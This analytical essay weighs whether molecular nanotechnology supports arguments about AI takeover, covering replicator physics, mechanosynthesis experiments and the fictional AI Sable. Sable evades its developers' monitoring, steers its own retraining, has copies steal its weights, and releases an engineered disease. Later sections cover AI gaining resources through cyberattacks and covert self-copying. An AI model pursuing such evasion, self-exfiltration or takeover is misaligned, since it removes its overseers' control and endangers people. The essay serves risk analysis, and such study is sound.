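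A correction in one of Yudkowsky and Soares's footnotes shows why such estimates need caution. In 2000 Freitas calculated that replicators living on air and sunlight could black out the sky in less than three days while consuming the biosphere, and he took this to be the fastest possible rate. They say Freitas was wrong, because he followed Drexler's *Nanosystems* in assuming that a single hit of radiation would disable a machine, and so gave his replicators heavy shielding, which slowed their growth. That assumption was cautious for judging whether such machines could work at all, but not for estimating how fast they could spread. Yudkowsky and Soares now regard his figure as neither an upper nor a lower limit, and say the true minimum might be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely isn't three years. A calculation gives a bound only if all its simplifications err in the same direction,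 which is hard to check for a machine that nobody has built.

### Does the lower bound hold?

The dispute is over whether a superintelligence could carry out the plan in *AGI Ruin*. If it could, it would do at least as well as that plan.

"Lower bound" has two meanings in this debate that are easy to confuse. Drexler's calculations, if they are right, set a lower bound on what physics permits. Yudkowsky needs a lower bound on what an AI could achieve if it started as a program on other people's computers and had to finish before anyone stopped it. For that, the AI must also find a design that works, get somebody to make the first tools, make the machines work outdoors, and do it all without anyone noticing.

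Yudkowsky and Soares accept that showing the technology to be physically possible doesn't show that early smarter-than-human AIs could build it. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because the work seems to them mostly a matter of thinking. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they add that a good enough thinker needs fewer and quicker tests. The lower bound is therefore as secure as that guess. Someone who gives the plan a 30 per cent chance of being achievable should put the same chance on a superintelligence doing at least this well, and the argument provides no lower bound for the other 70 per cent.

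Proponents also can't make up the shortfall by appealing to how clever a superintelligence would be. We can expect a superintelligence to improve on a plan that works, but if the plan can't work because its author overlooked some fact about chemistry, the superintelligence will only discover this sooner. It would be circular to say that a superintelligence is powerful enough to win because it could build these machines, and that it could build them because it is so powerful.

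Yudkowsky has some evidence that machines can quickly master problems people thought were out of reach. In *AGI Ruin*, he recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the way proteins fold. He says he heard this less often after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes. He also cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself.

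AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 are good reasons to distrust anyone who declares a particular step impossible. But AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed under exact rules, and AlphaFold 2 trained on the many protein structures that experimenters had already determined. There is no such record for diamond-like machines, and, as Yudkowsky himself points out, an AI couldn't practise building them through a million failures. It would have to apply what it had learned to very unfamiliar problems, and AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 don't show that an AI will have that ability.

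Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that engineering needs only one success. Centuries of failed flying machines did not show that flight was impossible, and a thousand unworkable takeover plans would not show that a superintelligence had no workable one. This reply is reasonable, but it is a disjunctive argument, which needs only one of several routes to work. It no longer depends on molecular machines, and it lacks the concrete, analysed example that Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology to provide.

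### Why they tell a story at all

Although the details are easy to attack, Yudkowsky and Soares include them because people ask for them. *Resources for Chapter 6*, another page of the supplement, lists questions that the book answers, including how an AI can threaten anyone while it is "stuck inside a computer". Replying that a superintelligence would think of something may be correct, but it sounds evasive.

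The LessWrong post *When discussing AI doom barriers* distinguishes between asking how an AI *would* survive without humans and asking how it *could*. The first question calls for a prediction, and "I can't predict it, because it would be cleverer than me" is a proper answer. Someone who asks the second wants to know whether survival is possible at all, and deserves an example. The post recommends treating most such questions as "could" questions. The listener has to be able to believe the example is possible, which makes nanotechnology an awkward choice because its feasibility is disputed.

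Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Why did you pick this setup?* that some people find the danger much more real once they vividly imagine one path to ruin. They say ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing, but they had room for only one.

### The story of Sable

That story fills three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. SuperSummary's study guide to the book outlines the plot. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, then leaves it running overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. A person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable has that night, according to a passage from the book quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that Galvanic's monitoring systems no longer recognize,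 and it arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen the habits it wants its later copies to have.

Galvanic then sells Sable to other companies. Copies of Sable coordinate, steal the trained model, and set up a secret version on 2,000 chips. Over the following months, Sable gathers money, recruits human helpers, and sabotages rival AI projects.

Sable still needs people to keep its computers running, so it doesn't try to kill everyone. Instead it arranges the release of an engineered disease that seems mild at first and later causes cancers. Only AI-designed treatments control the cancers, so to stay alive, people hand over computing power and jobs to AI. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots begin to replace the missing workers.

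Molecular machines appear only in the last of the three chapters. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals, and becomes a superintelligence. After about a week of experiments, it makes "neo-ribosomes", stronger versions of the cell's protein factories, which lead to self-replicating machines that build with elements from the air. The remaining humans die, either because Sable kills them or because its industry heats the planet until the oceans boil.

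So the argument here depends much less on nanotechnology than the one in *AGI Ruin*, where nanotechnology both kills everyone and frees the AI from human infrastructure. In a review of the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reads the robots and the nanotechnology as alternatives. Sable stops needing people when it has enough automated factories or invents nanotechnology, whichever comes first. On that reading, humanity has already lost, though nanotechnology may bring extinction sooner.

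In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They think Sable could just as well have gone straight from its first night to superintelligence, but that such a fast story would have felt less believable.

Some reviewers were unconvinced, though nanotechnology wasn't their main complaint. Alexander thought each dramatic twist gave readers another chance to dismiss the story as crazy. He particularly disliked the invented technique that makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more chips, because it seemed designed to make one AI suddenly dangerous. AI in Context left this technique out of its video retelling, reasoning that stronger versions of existing systems might be dangerous enough. In his Spectator review, *The end is nigh*, Ball (2025) called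 the book partly "third-rate sci-fi" and complained that it never explains why safeguards would inevitably fail. He described Sable's weapon as an engineered cancer and did not mention molecular machines.

Collier did notice the diamond-strength machines, and called them a "Yudkowsky classic" in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review in the magazine Asterisk. Her main objection was that the story relies on AI leaping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, which she thought the book barely defends. Alexander and Collier are both worried about AI themselves, so their doubts don't come from hostility to the subject. Even a perfect defence of nanotechnology would not answer their objections, which are to the events that lead up to it.

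### Best guess or illustration

Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their "actual best guess", yet in *Resources for Part II* they say the scenario isn't a prediction. They defend the ending in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* by arguing that the technologies a superintelligence would invent are hard to name, but that it is easier to predict those technologies would run close to the physical limits.

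These descriptions are compatible, because a best guess can be very unlikely. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the best guess for the exact sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but the chance of that sequence is 0.6 per cent. Someone could offer ten heads as their best guess and also use it to illustrate the safer claim that most tosses will be heads.

The authors also shaped the early chapters around what readers could believe, and the ending around what they themselves think physics allows. They chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", and they describe the result as "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since real events would include odd details that no reader would accept. It makes sense to treat Sable's rise as an illustration and the ending as a guess about the limits of technology.

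According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares say in the story's coda that only the ending is a genuine prediction, and by "ending" here they mean that humanity would lose. They are most confident of that, less confident that technology would approach the physical limits, and least confident about neo-ribosomes and the rest. This ordering is reasonable, but the claim about physical limits gives little support to the claim that humanity would lose. Sable already controls most of what matters by the time its technology nears those limits. An AI that is still hiding from its makers has to win with whatever it can build in its first months or years, and we can't infer what that is from where technology would eventually end up.

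The authors base their confidence that humanity would lose on a comparison with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anybody can predict that Stockfish will beat them, even though nobody can predict its moves. We know this because Stockfish has an enormous record of wins, under rules that everyone understands, from a starting position that gives both sides the same pieces. A superintelligence has no record, and even Stockfish can lose if it begins with too few pieces. Yudkowsky originally used nanotechnology to show that an AI confined to a computer would have the means to win. If the molecular machines are only an illustration, the argument needs another way to show that the AI would have those means.

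## The case that the technology cannot be assumed

Sceptics about molecular nanotechnology mostly argue that nobody has shown how to build such machines, and that designs on paper leave out the difficulties that defeat most new technologies. They seldom claim that it breaks a law of nature. If they are right, the lower-bound argument may fail, because it depends on a plan that a superintelligence could carry out. Some of their objections apply to any machine that builds by placing molecules, while others apply only to machines that have to multiply in the open air, as the nanotechnology scenario requires.

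### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known objections come from Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who argued with Drexler in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection is that a machine's fingers wouldn't all fit in the space where a reaction happens. A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the spot where the new bond forms, so a machine in full control of the reaction would have to hold many atoms at once, using fingers that are also made of atoms. His "sticky fingers" objection is that a tool can hold a reactive atom only by bonding to it, and the atom may then stay on the tool.

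Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay by a supporter of cryonics (the preservation of bodies at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them), summarizes his reply. A tool would carry a reactive group, bonded to its tip, to a chosen spot. The shape of the tool and the surface, and the limits on their movement, would determine which bonds formed and broke, so no finger would have to hold each neighbouring atom. Stickiness would depend on the relative strength of the bonds, since the tool would release the group if its own bond to the group broke before the group's new bond did.

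That is a fair account of *Nanosystems*, but Drexler's popular writing had given grounds for the attack. GiveWell quotes a line from *Engines of Creation* in which assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Drexler later told GiveWell that building "atom by atom" was a technically inaccurate popularization, and that his current proposal doesn't include a universal assembler. So Smalley was attacking something many readers believed Drexler had promised. Nobody GiveWell interviewed in 2015 suggested the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

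Ribosomes and enzymes already guide reactions to specific places, but they do it with soft molecules in water. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether chemists could get the same control outside water by pushing rigid tools into position, and in 2003 they had few experiments to draw on.

### Heat and stiffness

Richard Jones, a physicist who was at the University of Sheffield when GiveWell spoke to him, objects to the kind of machine Drexler proposes. At molecular size, everything shakes with heat and surfaces cling together. Jones thinks these conditions favour soft machines like the ones in cells. Proteins fold because their parts jostle and stick, and molecules in a cell reach the molecules they bind to by drifting about. A machine made of rigid gears and arms has to resist the same forces.

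A standard formula shows how serious the shaking is. If something holds a part in place with stiffness *k*, at absolute temperature *T*, the part typically strays by

x = √(k_B T / k),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times as stiff wanders by only 0.02 nanometres. *Nanosystems* calls for a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, so the floppy arm would miss its target and the stiff one would hit it.

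Heat therefore doesn't rule out Drexler's machines, but it explains why he wanted them to be as stiff as diamond. Heat also makes it harder to see how the first stiff parts would be made. Drexler would prefer to start with a microscopic printer that is made of biological molecules and works in solution. According to GiveWell, it would be accurate to about a nanometre, and thermal shaking would prevent it from positioning small molecules. Drexler expects such soft machines to lead to hard ones. Jones also prefers to start with soft machines, but he doubts that they would lead to hard ones. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more hopeful about starting with hard materials and a scanning probe microscope.

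Experimenters can also reduce the shaking by cooling everything. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, parts stray about a ninth as far as they do at room temperature. That helps in a laboratory, but not in a machine that has to work outdoors.

### Two carbon atoms on a diamond

In 2000 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle informally began what became the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group whose long-term goal was a desktop factory that would make diamond-like products. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions. In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials reviewed the group's published work to judge whether Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" were a realistic threat, and found that nearly all of the work was theoretical.

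One of the papers studies roughly the smallest useful job such a factory could do: putting two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leaving them there. The physicist compares this to laying bricks by gluing each brick to your hand, gluing it to the wall, and then tearing your hand away. The proposed tool is a small diamond-like cage with germanium or silicon atoms instead of carbon at two corners. The pair of carbon atoms is bonded to those corners in the hope that it will come off easily.

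The simulations went as follows.

1. The tool is stable on its own. But if two loaded tools meet, they can fuse. A tool can also spoil itself by pulling hydrogen atoms off its neighbour, because the hydrogen then sticks to the carbon pair it is carrying. A factory would need many tools working close together, so it would have to keep them apart.
2. When the tool touches the diamond, the carbon pair bonds to the surface while still bonded to the tool. This lowers the energy by about 3 electronvolts (eV), so it happens readily. An electronvolt is a convenient unit for single bonds, and breaking a strong one takes about 5.
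3. Pulling the tool away while leaving the carbon behind means climbing an energy barrier of about 5 eV. A machine can supply that much energy by pulling.
4. Pulling the carbon back off the diamond takes about 1 eV less, so the tool tends to leave with its cargo. With germanium, placement failed four times out of five. With silicon, it failed every time.

This is a quantitative version of Smalley's sticky-fingers objection. A later paper from the same programme claimed that, in a better simulation, the germanium tool placed the carbon every time. The physicist found it strange that the higher-energy outcome always occurred, but admitted to not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force. One reader pointed out that the atoms' vibrations could favour the other outcome. So even in simulation, it remained unclear whether the tool would release the carbon.

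Moriarty's group was the only one in the collaboration to experiment on diamond. He had criticized the idea in detail in a 2004 debate with one of its supporters, but thought it deserved a proper test. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the work with about $3 million over five years, starting in October 2008. The group gave up on diamond after ten months. Moriarty explained that the surface was extraordinarily hard to work with, and apparently only one team had ever imaged its individual atoms. Without such images, experimenters can't tell whether they have placed anything. The group moved to silicon and used a microscope tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch, which was an achievement but did not add any atoms.

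The collaboration's roadmap called for working diamond mechanosynthesis, then programmable assembly, then many parallel assembly lines, all by 2023, with commercial nanofactories by 2030. By 2023 the collaboration had not placed a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The physicist called the field "fairly dead" and guessed that at the current pace a Drexler-style nanofactory was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

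The missed schedule is weak evidence that the chemistry can't work, because the project was tiny. The collaboration estimated that it had about $0.2 million a year in donated time and equipment from 2001 to 2007, and about $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. It had wanted $1 million to $5 million a year. The trouble with imaging is more informative, because the work stalled on a practical problem that years of calculations for designing a tool had not considered.

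### Progress on silicon

The field has since revived, using silicon. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing, has released three papers on mechanosynthesis since December 2025, and all three list Freitas and Merkle among their co-authors.

The company's method addresses an old weakness of scanning probe microscopes. Normally a sharp metal tip scans a flat surface, and nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes it a poor chemical tool. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse setup. The moving probe ends in a flat, clean terrace of silicon crystal, and tall molecules of the same design stand on the surface opposite. Each molecule produces an image of the terrace as the probe passes over it,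 and can also react with the terrace.

The molecule has a cage like that of adamantane, the smallest of what chemists call diamondoids, but with one germanium atom in it. The cage stands on three legs and carries two carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves a highly reactive end. The experimenters then set the voltage to zero and bring the two sides together mechanically, going a little deeper and taking a new picture with each attempt, until something changes.

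Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then added carbon. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the surface to make a reactive site and placed a pair of carbon atoms there. They arranged nine pairs in an X, and also placed second pairs on top of the first to make chains of four carbon atoms. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. When they replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, the new tool removed silicon every time.

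| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Complete a second four-carbon chain beside the first | 4 K | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
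| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

(Temperatures are in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. Room temperature is about 293 K.)

These results are strong evidence against the sticky-fingers objection in its general form. In more than nine attempts out of ten, the tool held its carbon until it reached the right place and then released it. *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that both of Smalley's problems were design problems, at least in these limited systems. I am slightly more cautious about drawing that conclusion for the fat-fingers problem.

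Crowding made the reaction harder to control, but the yield only fell to 84 per cent when the target had a four-carbon chain next to it. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the incoming carbon sometimes bonded to that chain.

The experiments also show the limits of simple calculations. Cowie and colleagues estimated the strength of the carbon's bond to the tool at 5.200 eV and that of its new bond to the silicon at 5.139 eV. Those figures slightly favor the carbon staying on the tool, but in practice it nearly always transferred to the silicon. A fuller simulation reproduced the transfer, but only the experiments showed how often it happens.

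A success rate of 93 per cent is impressive for chemistry but far too low for manufacturing. At that rate, without error correction, a structure that took 100 steps would come out right about once in a thousand attempts. Drexler's imagined replicator has up to 150 million atoms. Placing that many two at a time would take 75 million steps, and an even chance of a flawless copy would require a failure rate of no more than about one step in a hundred million. The attempts at 77 K all succeeded, but by the statistical method that Blue and colleagues use, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4 per cent.

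A real design could tolerate some faults and repair others. Blue and colleagues have made a start on repair. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they found and removed it. But they inspected the site with a microscope far larger than anything they were building with it.

There are also reasons to wait for confirmation. The papers are preprints, and everyone who wrote the silicon-removal paper works or has worked for the company, which keeps the underlying data private as intellectual property. No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the results yet.

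Nobody has yet used these methods to build a piece of diamond, a gear or a moving arm. The longest carbon chain built this way has four atoms, and the largest pattern made by removing silicon atoms involved removing about ten. Each molecular tool works once, then the experimenters switch to a new one, and chemists make the tools in flasks. Self-replication would require a machine that makes and reloads its own tools, and work on that has barely begun.

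### From protein to diamond

Yudkowsky's plan begins with proteins, not a microscope in a vacuum chamber, and the proteins would make successively harder tools. In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger bhauth replied to him on this step. Yudkowsky had written that he saw little reason to think it "physically (rather than informationally) difficult" for a set of enzymes to make diamond. He thought evolution had simply never produced the right combination.

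According to bhauth, the difficulty of building diamond with enzymes is physical. Each carbon atom inside a diamond is bonded to four others, and the fourth bond is the hard one to make. Enzymes often join carbon atoms, for instance when they build fats, but they rely on neighbouring chemical groups to stabilize the molecule during the reaction. Many of these reactions also need a temporary double bond, which a carbon atom can't form if it already has three fixed bonds. That leaves extremely reactive intermediates, which bhauth argues enzymes cannot stabilize. Bones, by contrast, contain calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. One commenter first thought enzymes might be able to build diamond, but later called it very hard while still seeing a few routes that might work.

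The Ottawa experiments fit this argument. Their tool has a highly reactive carbon end, which survives because it sits in a vacuum close to absolute zero, with almost nothing nearby to react with. In warm water it would react with the first molecule it touched. A chain of protein tools might still lead to diamond, perhaps by first making some intermediate material. But this chemistry is a reason to doubt the protein-made, atom-placing device on which Yudkowsky and Soares's whole sequence depends.

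Yudkowsky also treats diamond as a standard of strength that flesh and bone fall far short of. In reply, bhauth points out that a material's strength depends largely on its flaws and on how cracks spread. Thin films of manufactured diamond break under tension of 230 to 410 megapascals, less than a hundredth of the 50,000 that *Nanosystems* lists as achievable. Spider silk can be stronger than steel of the same thickness, and wood can be stronger than structural steel of the same weight. Evolution has also used rotation more than Yudkowsky suggests, for example in the motors that unwind and repair DNA.

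These points rightly correct the claim that biology is feeble, but they weaken the scenario less than the argument about enzymes does. A machine built with every atom in place would have few flaws where cracks could start, and the Nanofactory Collaboration expects its products to resemble complex composites more than brittle crystals. One reader of the exchange asked why machines that only need to spread and kill would have to be especially strong, and the answer isn't obvious. But if they could be made of protein, they would be a new kind of organism, and the case for them would rest on biology instead of on *Nanosystems*.

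### Machines that live in the open

The Nanofactory Collaboration describes a nanofactory that is very different from a diamondoid bacterium. It takes in simple fuels such as propane or acetylene, runs on electricity and needs a cooling system. Its tools are usually assumed to work in an ultra-high vacuum, or possibly in an inert fluid.

*Mechanosynthesis* answers that a product need not operate in the conditions in which it was made. Computer chips, for example, are made in vacuum chambers and clean rooms but work outside them. This is a good reply for a factory's products, but it doesn't help a replicator, which has to make its own copies wherever it happens to be. Drexler's replicator floated in a bottle of suitable chemicals, but one in the open would need to carry a sealed workshop inside it, let in raw materials while keeping out stray oxygen and water, and then build another sealed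 workshop.

A self-copying machine would also have to get rid of heat. Suppose a machine made of carbon gives off 5.5 eV, about the energy of a strong carbon-carbon bond, for every atom it puts in place. That comes to 44 million joules per kilogram built. If the machines copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, as Drexler imagined, each kilogram gives off 44 kilowatts. Full sunlight supplies roughly one kilowatt per square metre, so even with perfect solar panels, a square metre of ground could support only about 23 grams of machines copying at that rate. A more efficient design would do better, but any design would slow down once the machines began to compete for light.

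In 2000 Freitas argued that replicators could not consume the biosphere both quickly and secretly, because they would give off waste heat. The faster they worked, the more they would warm their surroundings and the sooner somebody would notice. If they worked slowly enough to avoid that, people would have longer to respond. The argument is strong against grey goo that burns the biomass it consumes. It is weaker against machines that run on sunlight, because most of that energy would have warmed the ground anyway, and weaker still against a targeted attack, which needs far fewer machines. It is about speed and concealment, and assumes that the replicators work.

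### Impossible, undemonstrated or far off

Of these objections, only Smalley's was meant to show that molecular assembly is impossible in general, and the silicon experiments have made it hard to defend. The argument about enzymes may show that one route won't work. That would hurt Yudkowsky's plan, which depends on that route, but it wouldn't rule out molecular nanotechnology.

Most of the remaining objections support only the weaker conclusion that the technology is possible, as far as anyone knows, but undemonstrated. These include Jones's doubts about getting from soft machines to hard ones, the error rates, and the problem of building in the open. A 2006 review by the US National Academies reached a similar conclusion. According to GiveWell, the reviewers identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but said that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot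 be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence that such machines were possible. But it gave the subject only a couple of pages and relied largely on Drexler's exchange with Smalley and the opinion of another chemist.

The lack of a demonstration is enough to weaken the lower-bound argument. Yudkowsky's argument requires machines that replicate outdoors, and the evidence for those is much weaker than the evidence for placing carbon on cold silicon. Someone could reasonably think that a nanofactory will work one day and still doubt that anything like a diamondoid bacterium will ever work.

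The missed roadmap and the physicist's guess of 60 years support a third claim, that the technology is far off at the pace of human research. Even this is disputed. In 2015 Drexler and Chris Phoenix told GiveWell that a serious form of the technology might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Jones blamed the slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science. The Ottawa results partly support Drexler's side, since a well-funded team managed in a few years what the collaboration had not, though by choosing an easier surface. They justify shortening the 60-year guess somewhat, but most of the work it covered remains to be done. All of these estimates assume that people do the research, and an AI might progress at a different pace.

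## The case for making the argument without nanotechnology

Some people who think AI could be catastrophic would drop nanotechnology from the argument whether or not the chemistry works. They say a listener who doubts that assemblers would work shouldn't have to settle that doubt before hearing why a powerful AI would be dangerous. If the conclusion has other support, including the disputed premise mainly gives people a reason to stop listening.

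A reader called leplen made an early version of the complaint in *For FAI*, posted on LessWrong in 2013. Leplen was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, and the work involved thinking up new arrangements of atoms. Leplen doubted that a lack of intelligence was the only obstacle to molecular nanotechnology, though the post doesn't call it impossible. It compares the task to building any chosen LEGO model by shaking the box while blindfolded. Commenters objected that this describes ordinary chemistry, and Yudkowsky and Soares later used nearly the same image to describe ordinary chemistry.

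Leplen mainly argued that nanotechnology is irrelevant to the case. Leplen was already convinced that an AI smarter than humans could take over the Earth, but expected it to use the methods ambitious people have always used, such as manipulating others, rigging elections and killing enemies. Leplen thought molecular nanotechnology was less likely than the AI itself, and therefore a burdensome detail, which makes a story more vivid but less probable.

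The example also harmed the field's credibility. Leplen was nervous about sharing writing on AI risk with colleagues, and would have dismissed the whole subject as soft science fiction if other essays on the site had not built up goodwill before the step from smart computer to nanobots came up. Leplen feared that the example would put off physicists and others who notice when an explanation skips the hard part, and thought the field was trying to attract these people.

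This is one reader's reaction, as leplen acknowledged. A commenter agreed, saying that chemists commonly find the idea preposterous and have good reason to suspect crackpots when they hear people talk casually about an AI that orders a few enzymes and soon commands a nanobot army. The commenter's claim is also only an impression, but at least some well-qualified scientists, such as Smalley and Jones, do object.

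### Replies to leplen

Yudkowsky replied that *Nanosystems* was the standard reference and that people had already had this discussion. Leplen answered that Yudkowsky could consider a point settled while his audience did not. He argued that if the idea was controversial even on LessWrong, where readers were unusually sympathetic to such technology, it would meet more resistance elsewhere.

Yudkowsky then objected that leplen had first complained that the physics was missing and, when shown a book full of it, had switched to saying that the subject was bad publicity. He wanted leplen to say "oops" before changing the subject. The objection was fair about the physics, but the title of leplen's post had asked about publicity from the start, and a reference to a long technical book doesn't answer that question. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, has since compared such replies to telling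 people that they can't dismiss homeopathy until they have read its journals. Few people will read that much about an idea they already find implausible.

Another commenter criticized leplen's alternative as parochial, arguing that manipulation looks easy to us because human brains are specialized for dealing with other humans, and that an AI might find chemistry easier. Leplen answered that a mind programmed by people would probably think somewhat like them, and that people control many of the resources a young AI would need. Leplen's answer looks stronger now that there are language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

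One defender valued nanotechnology as a teaching aid. Many newcomers assume that a computer would always need people and so would never kill them, and nanotechnology gives them an easy way to imagine otherwise. Someone replied that the Devil would work equally well. The defender answered that better arguments take longer to explain, and that critics can't refute this one because they can only say that the technology isn't guaranteed to work. This is a weak defence, because a listener who thinks a premise is unsupported doesn't need to refute it.

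One commenter in the thread replied more usefully by asking what people would do differently if they believed in nanotechnology. If the same precautions made sense either way, advocates could leave it out of the argument without losing anything. But an AI that could invent new weapons might require much stricter precautions than one that could only rig elections. In that case, advocates who spoke only of elections might attract supporters who opposed the precautions that were needed. Leplen's proposal is therefore safest when the recommended policy doesn't depend on which route an AI would take.

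### Things people can already do

A LessWrong writer distinguishes between how an AI *would* do something and how it *could*. It follows that someone who asks how an AI could do something should hear about things that people have already done. For example, an AI could make ice without inventing a new technology, by ordering an ice-maker and hiring someone to plug it in. Similarly, an AI confined to the internet could hold computers and data to ransom, cut the power to buildings through smart meters, or disable network-connected cars.

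After a TED talk, Chris Anderson asked Yudkowsky to sketch one or two ways in which an AI might gain control of physical resources. Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. People then could build it and still be surprised by the cold air, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The comparison explains why nobody can predict an AI's method, but it doesn't include an example that a doubter could check, such as a ransomware attack, which anyone can look up in a few minutes.

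Familiar examples also have a drawback, because a listener who hears about hacking may decide that better computer security would solve the problem. The LessWrong writer accepts this, reasoning that someone who believes in a threat that looks fixable is still closer to the truth than someone who thinks an AI could never affect the physical world.

The examples also prove less than the nanotechnology scenario is meant to prove. Control of phones, cars and electricity would let an AI coerce people, but killing everyone while keeping the power stations and chip factories running is harder. The same writer suggests that it might take a great many robots. An AI might build these itself or wait for people to build them. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about future industry, which readers can't look up as they can a ransomware attack.

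Since the middle of 2026, advocates have been able to cite documented cases in which AI agents, rather than human criminals, entered real computer systems without authorization. These cases show that an AI can act outside the limits its developers set, and they are better evidence of this than a hypothetical attack. They are also a good answer to someone who thinks a program can do only what its owners intend. They don't show that the agents could have kept an economy running without people or caused human extinction.

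### An AI without the science fiction

In his blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?*, Ricón tried to build the whole case for AI risk on familiar abilities. He found that writers on AI risk had said a lot about why an AI might have harmful goals, but much less about how it would win. When they did discuss how, they often relied on nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or superhuman powers of manipulation.

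He therefore assumed that none of these would be available. In his version, nanotechnology can do no more than biology already does, and any new weapons would look familiar to a present-day engineer. The AI is no better at deceiving people than the most skilled human con artist, and it can improve itself only a little. But it has fast reactions, perfect memory and the ability to make plans too complex for people to work out in a reasonable time. Ricón uses "sci-fi" to mean future inventions whose course is still unclear, not impossible ones, and he thinks an argument should use no more premises than it needs.

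To show how much power would remain without nanotechnology, Ricón imagines that everyone at Google could share thoughts directly, remember whatever they liked and think a hundred times as fast. Much of the effort in a large company goes into coordinating people who each know only part of the work, and this company would avoid nearly all of it. He thinks such a company could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

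Ricón then describes past cyberattacks. The Stuxnet malware destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and showed that an attack can reach machines with no internet connection if somebody carelessly plugs in an infected USB drive. In 2021 a US pipeline operator paid $5 million to resume operations after an attack. He thinks an AI could very plausibly get resources in such ways, though he is unsure how much worse it would make an existing problem.

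Ricón is more doubtful that an AI could copy itself all over the internet. His example is GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which needed about 350 gigabytes of memory to load. Home computers have far less, so an AI at least that large would have to get into big data centres, which he thinks are fairly secure. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher who reviewed the essay, thought an AI could run across scattered machines more easily than Ricón supposed, and could take over part of a data centre without the owners noticing.

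This dispute is easier to make progress on than the one about diamondoid bacteria because it concerns machines that exist. Engineers can measure how much memory a model needs and how much it slows down when its parts are in different cities. Ricón cites a simulation in which training large models over the internet took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long. Both sides may still be wrong about a future AI.

Ricón also thinks concrete scenarios are useful for defence. Someone who expects an AI to use hacking, for example, can look for flaws in widely used software before an attacker finds them. People have little reason to study possible attacks if they assume that a superintelligence will always find a way. He therefore recommends trying to make the world harder for a hostile AI to overcome, as well as working on giving AIs safe aims.

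Ricón's case is narrower than the usual one. He stipulates that the AI's goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable and that safety research has failed, so he still needs a separate argument that anyone would build such a system. The Google comparison also relies heavily on the reader's intuition. Readers can easily agree that this company would be extremely powerful, but it is harder to say how it would kill everyone, or how long "enough time" would be. Ricón presents the case as a first step and says that the risks left after these exclusions are only part of the total. Readers who accept it can then consider more speculative dangers.

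### Losing control without a secret weapon

Ricón's AI is hostile from the beginning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a more gradual failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks failure probably won't match the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

His alternative has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe because that is not the same as what they care about. In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, much as competition does in economies and ecosystems. Such patterns could come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns.

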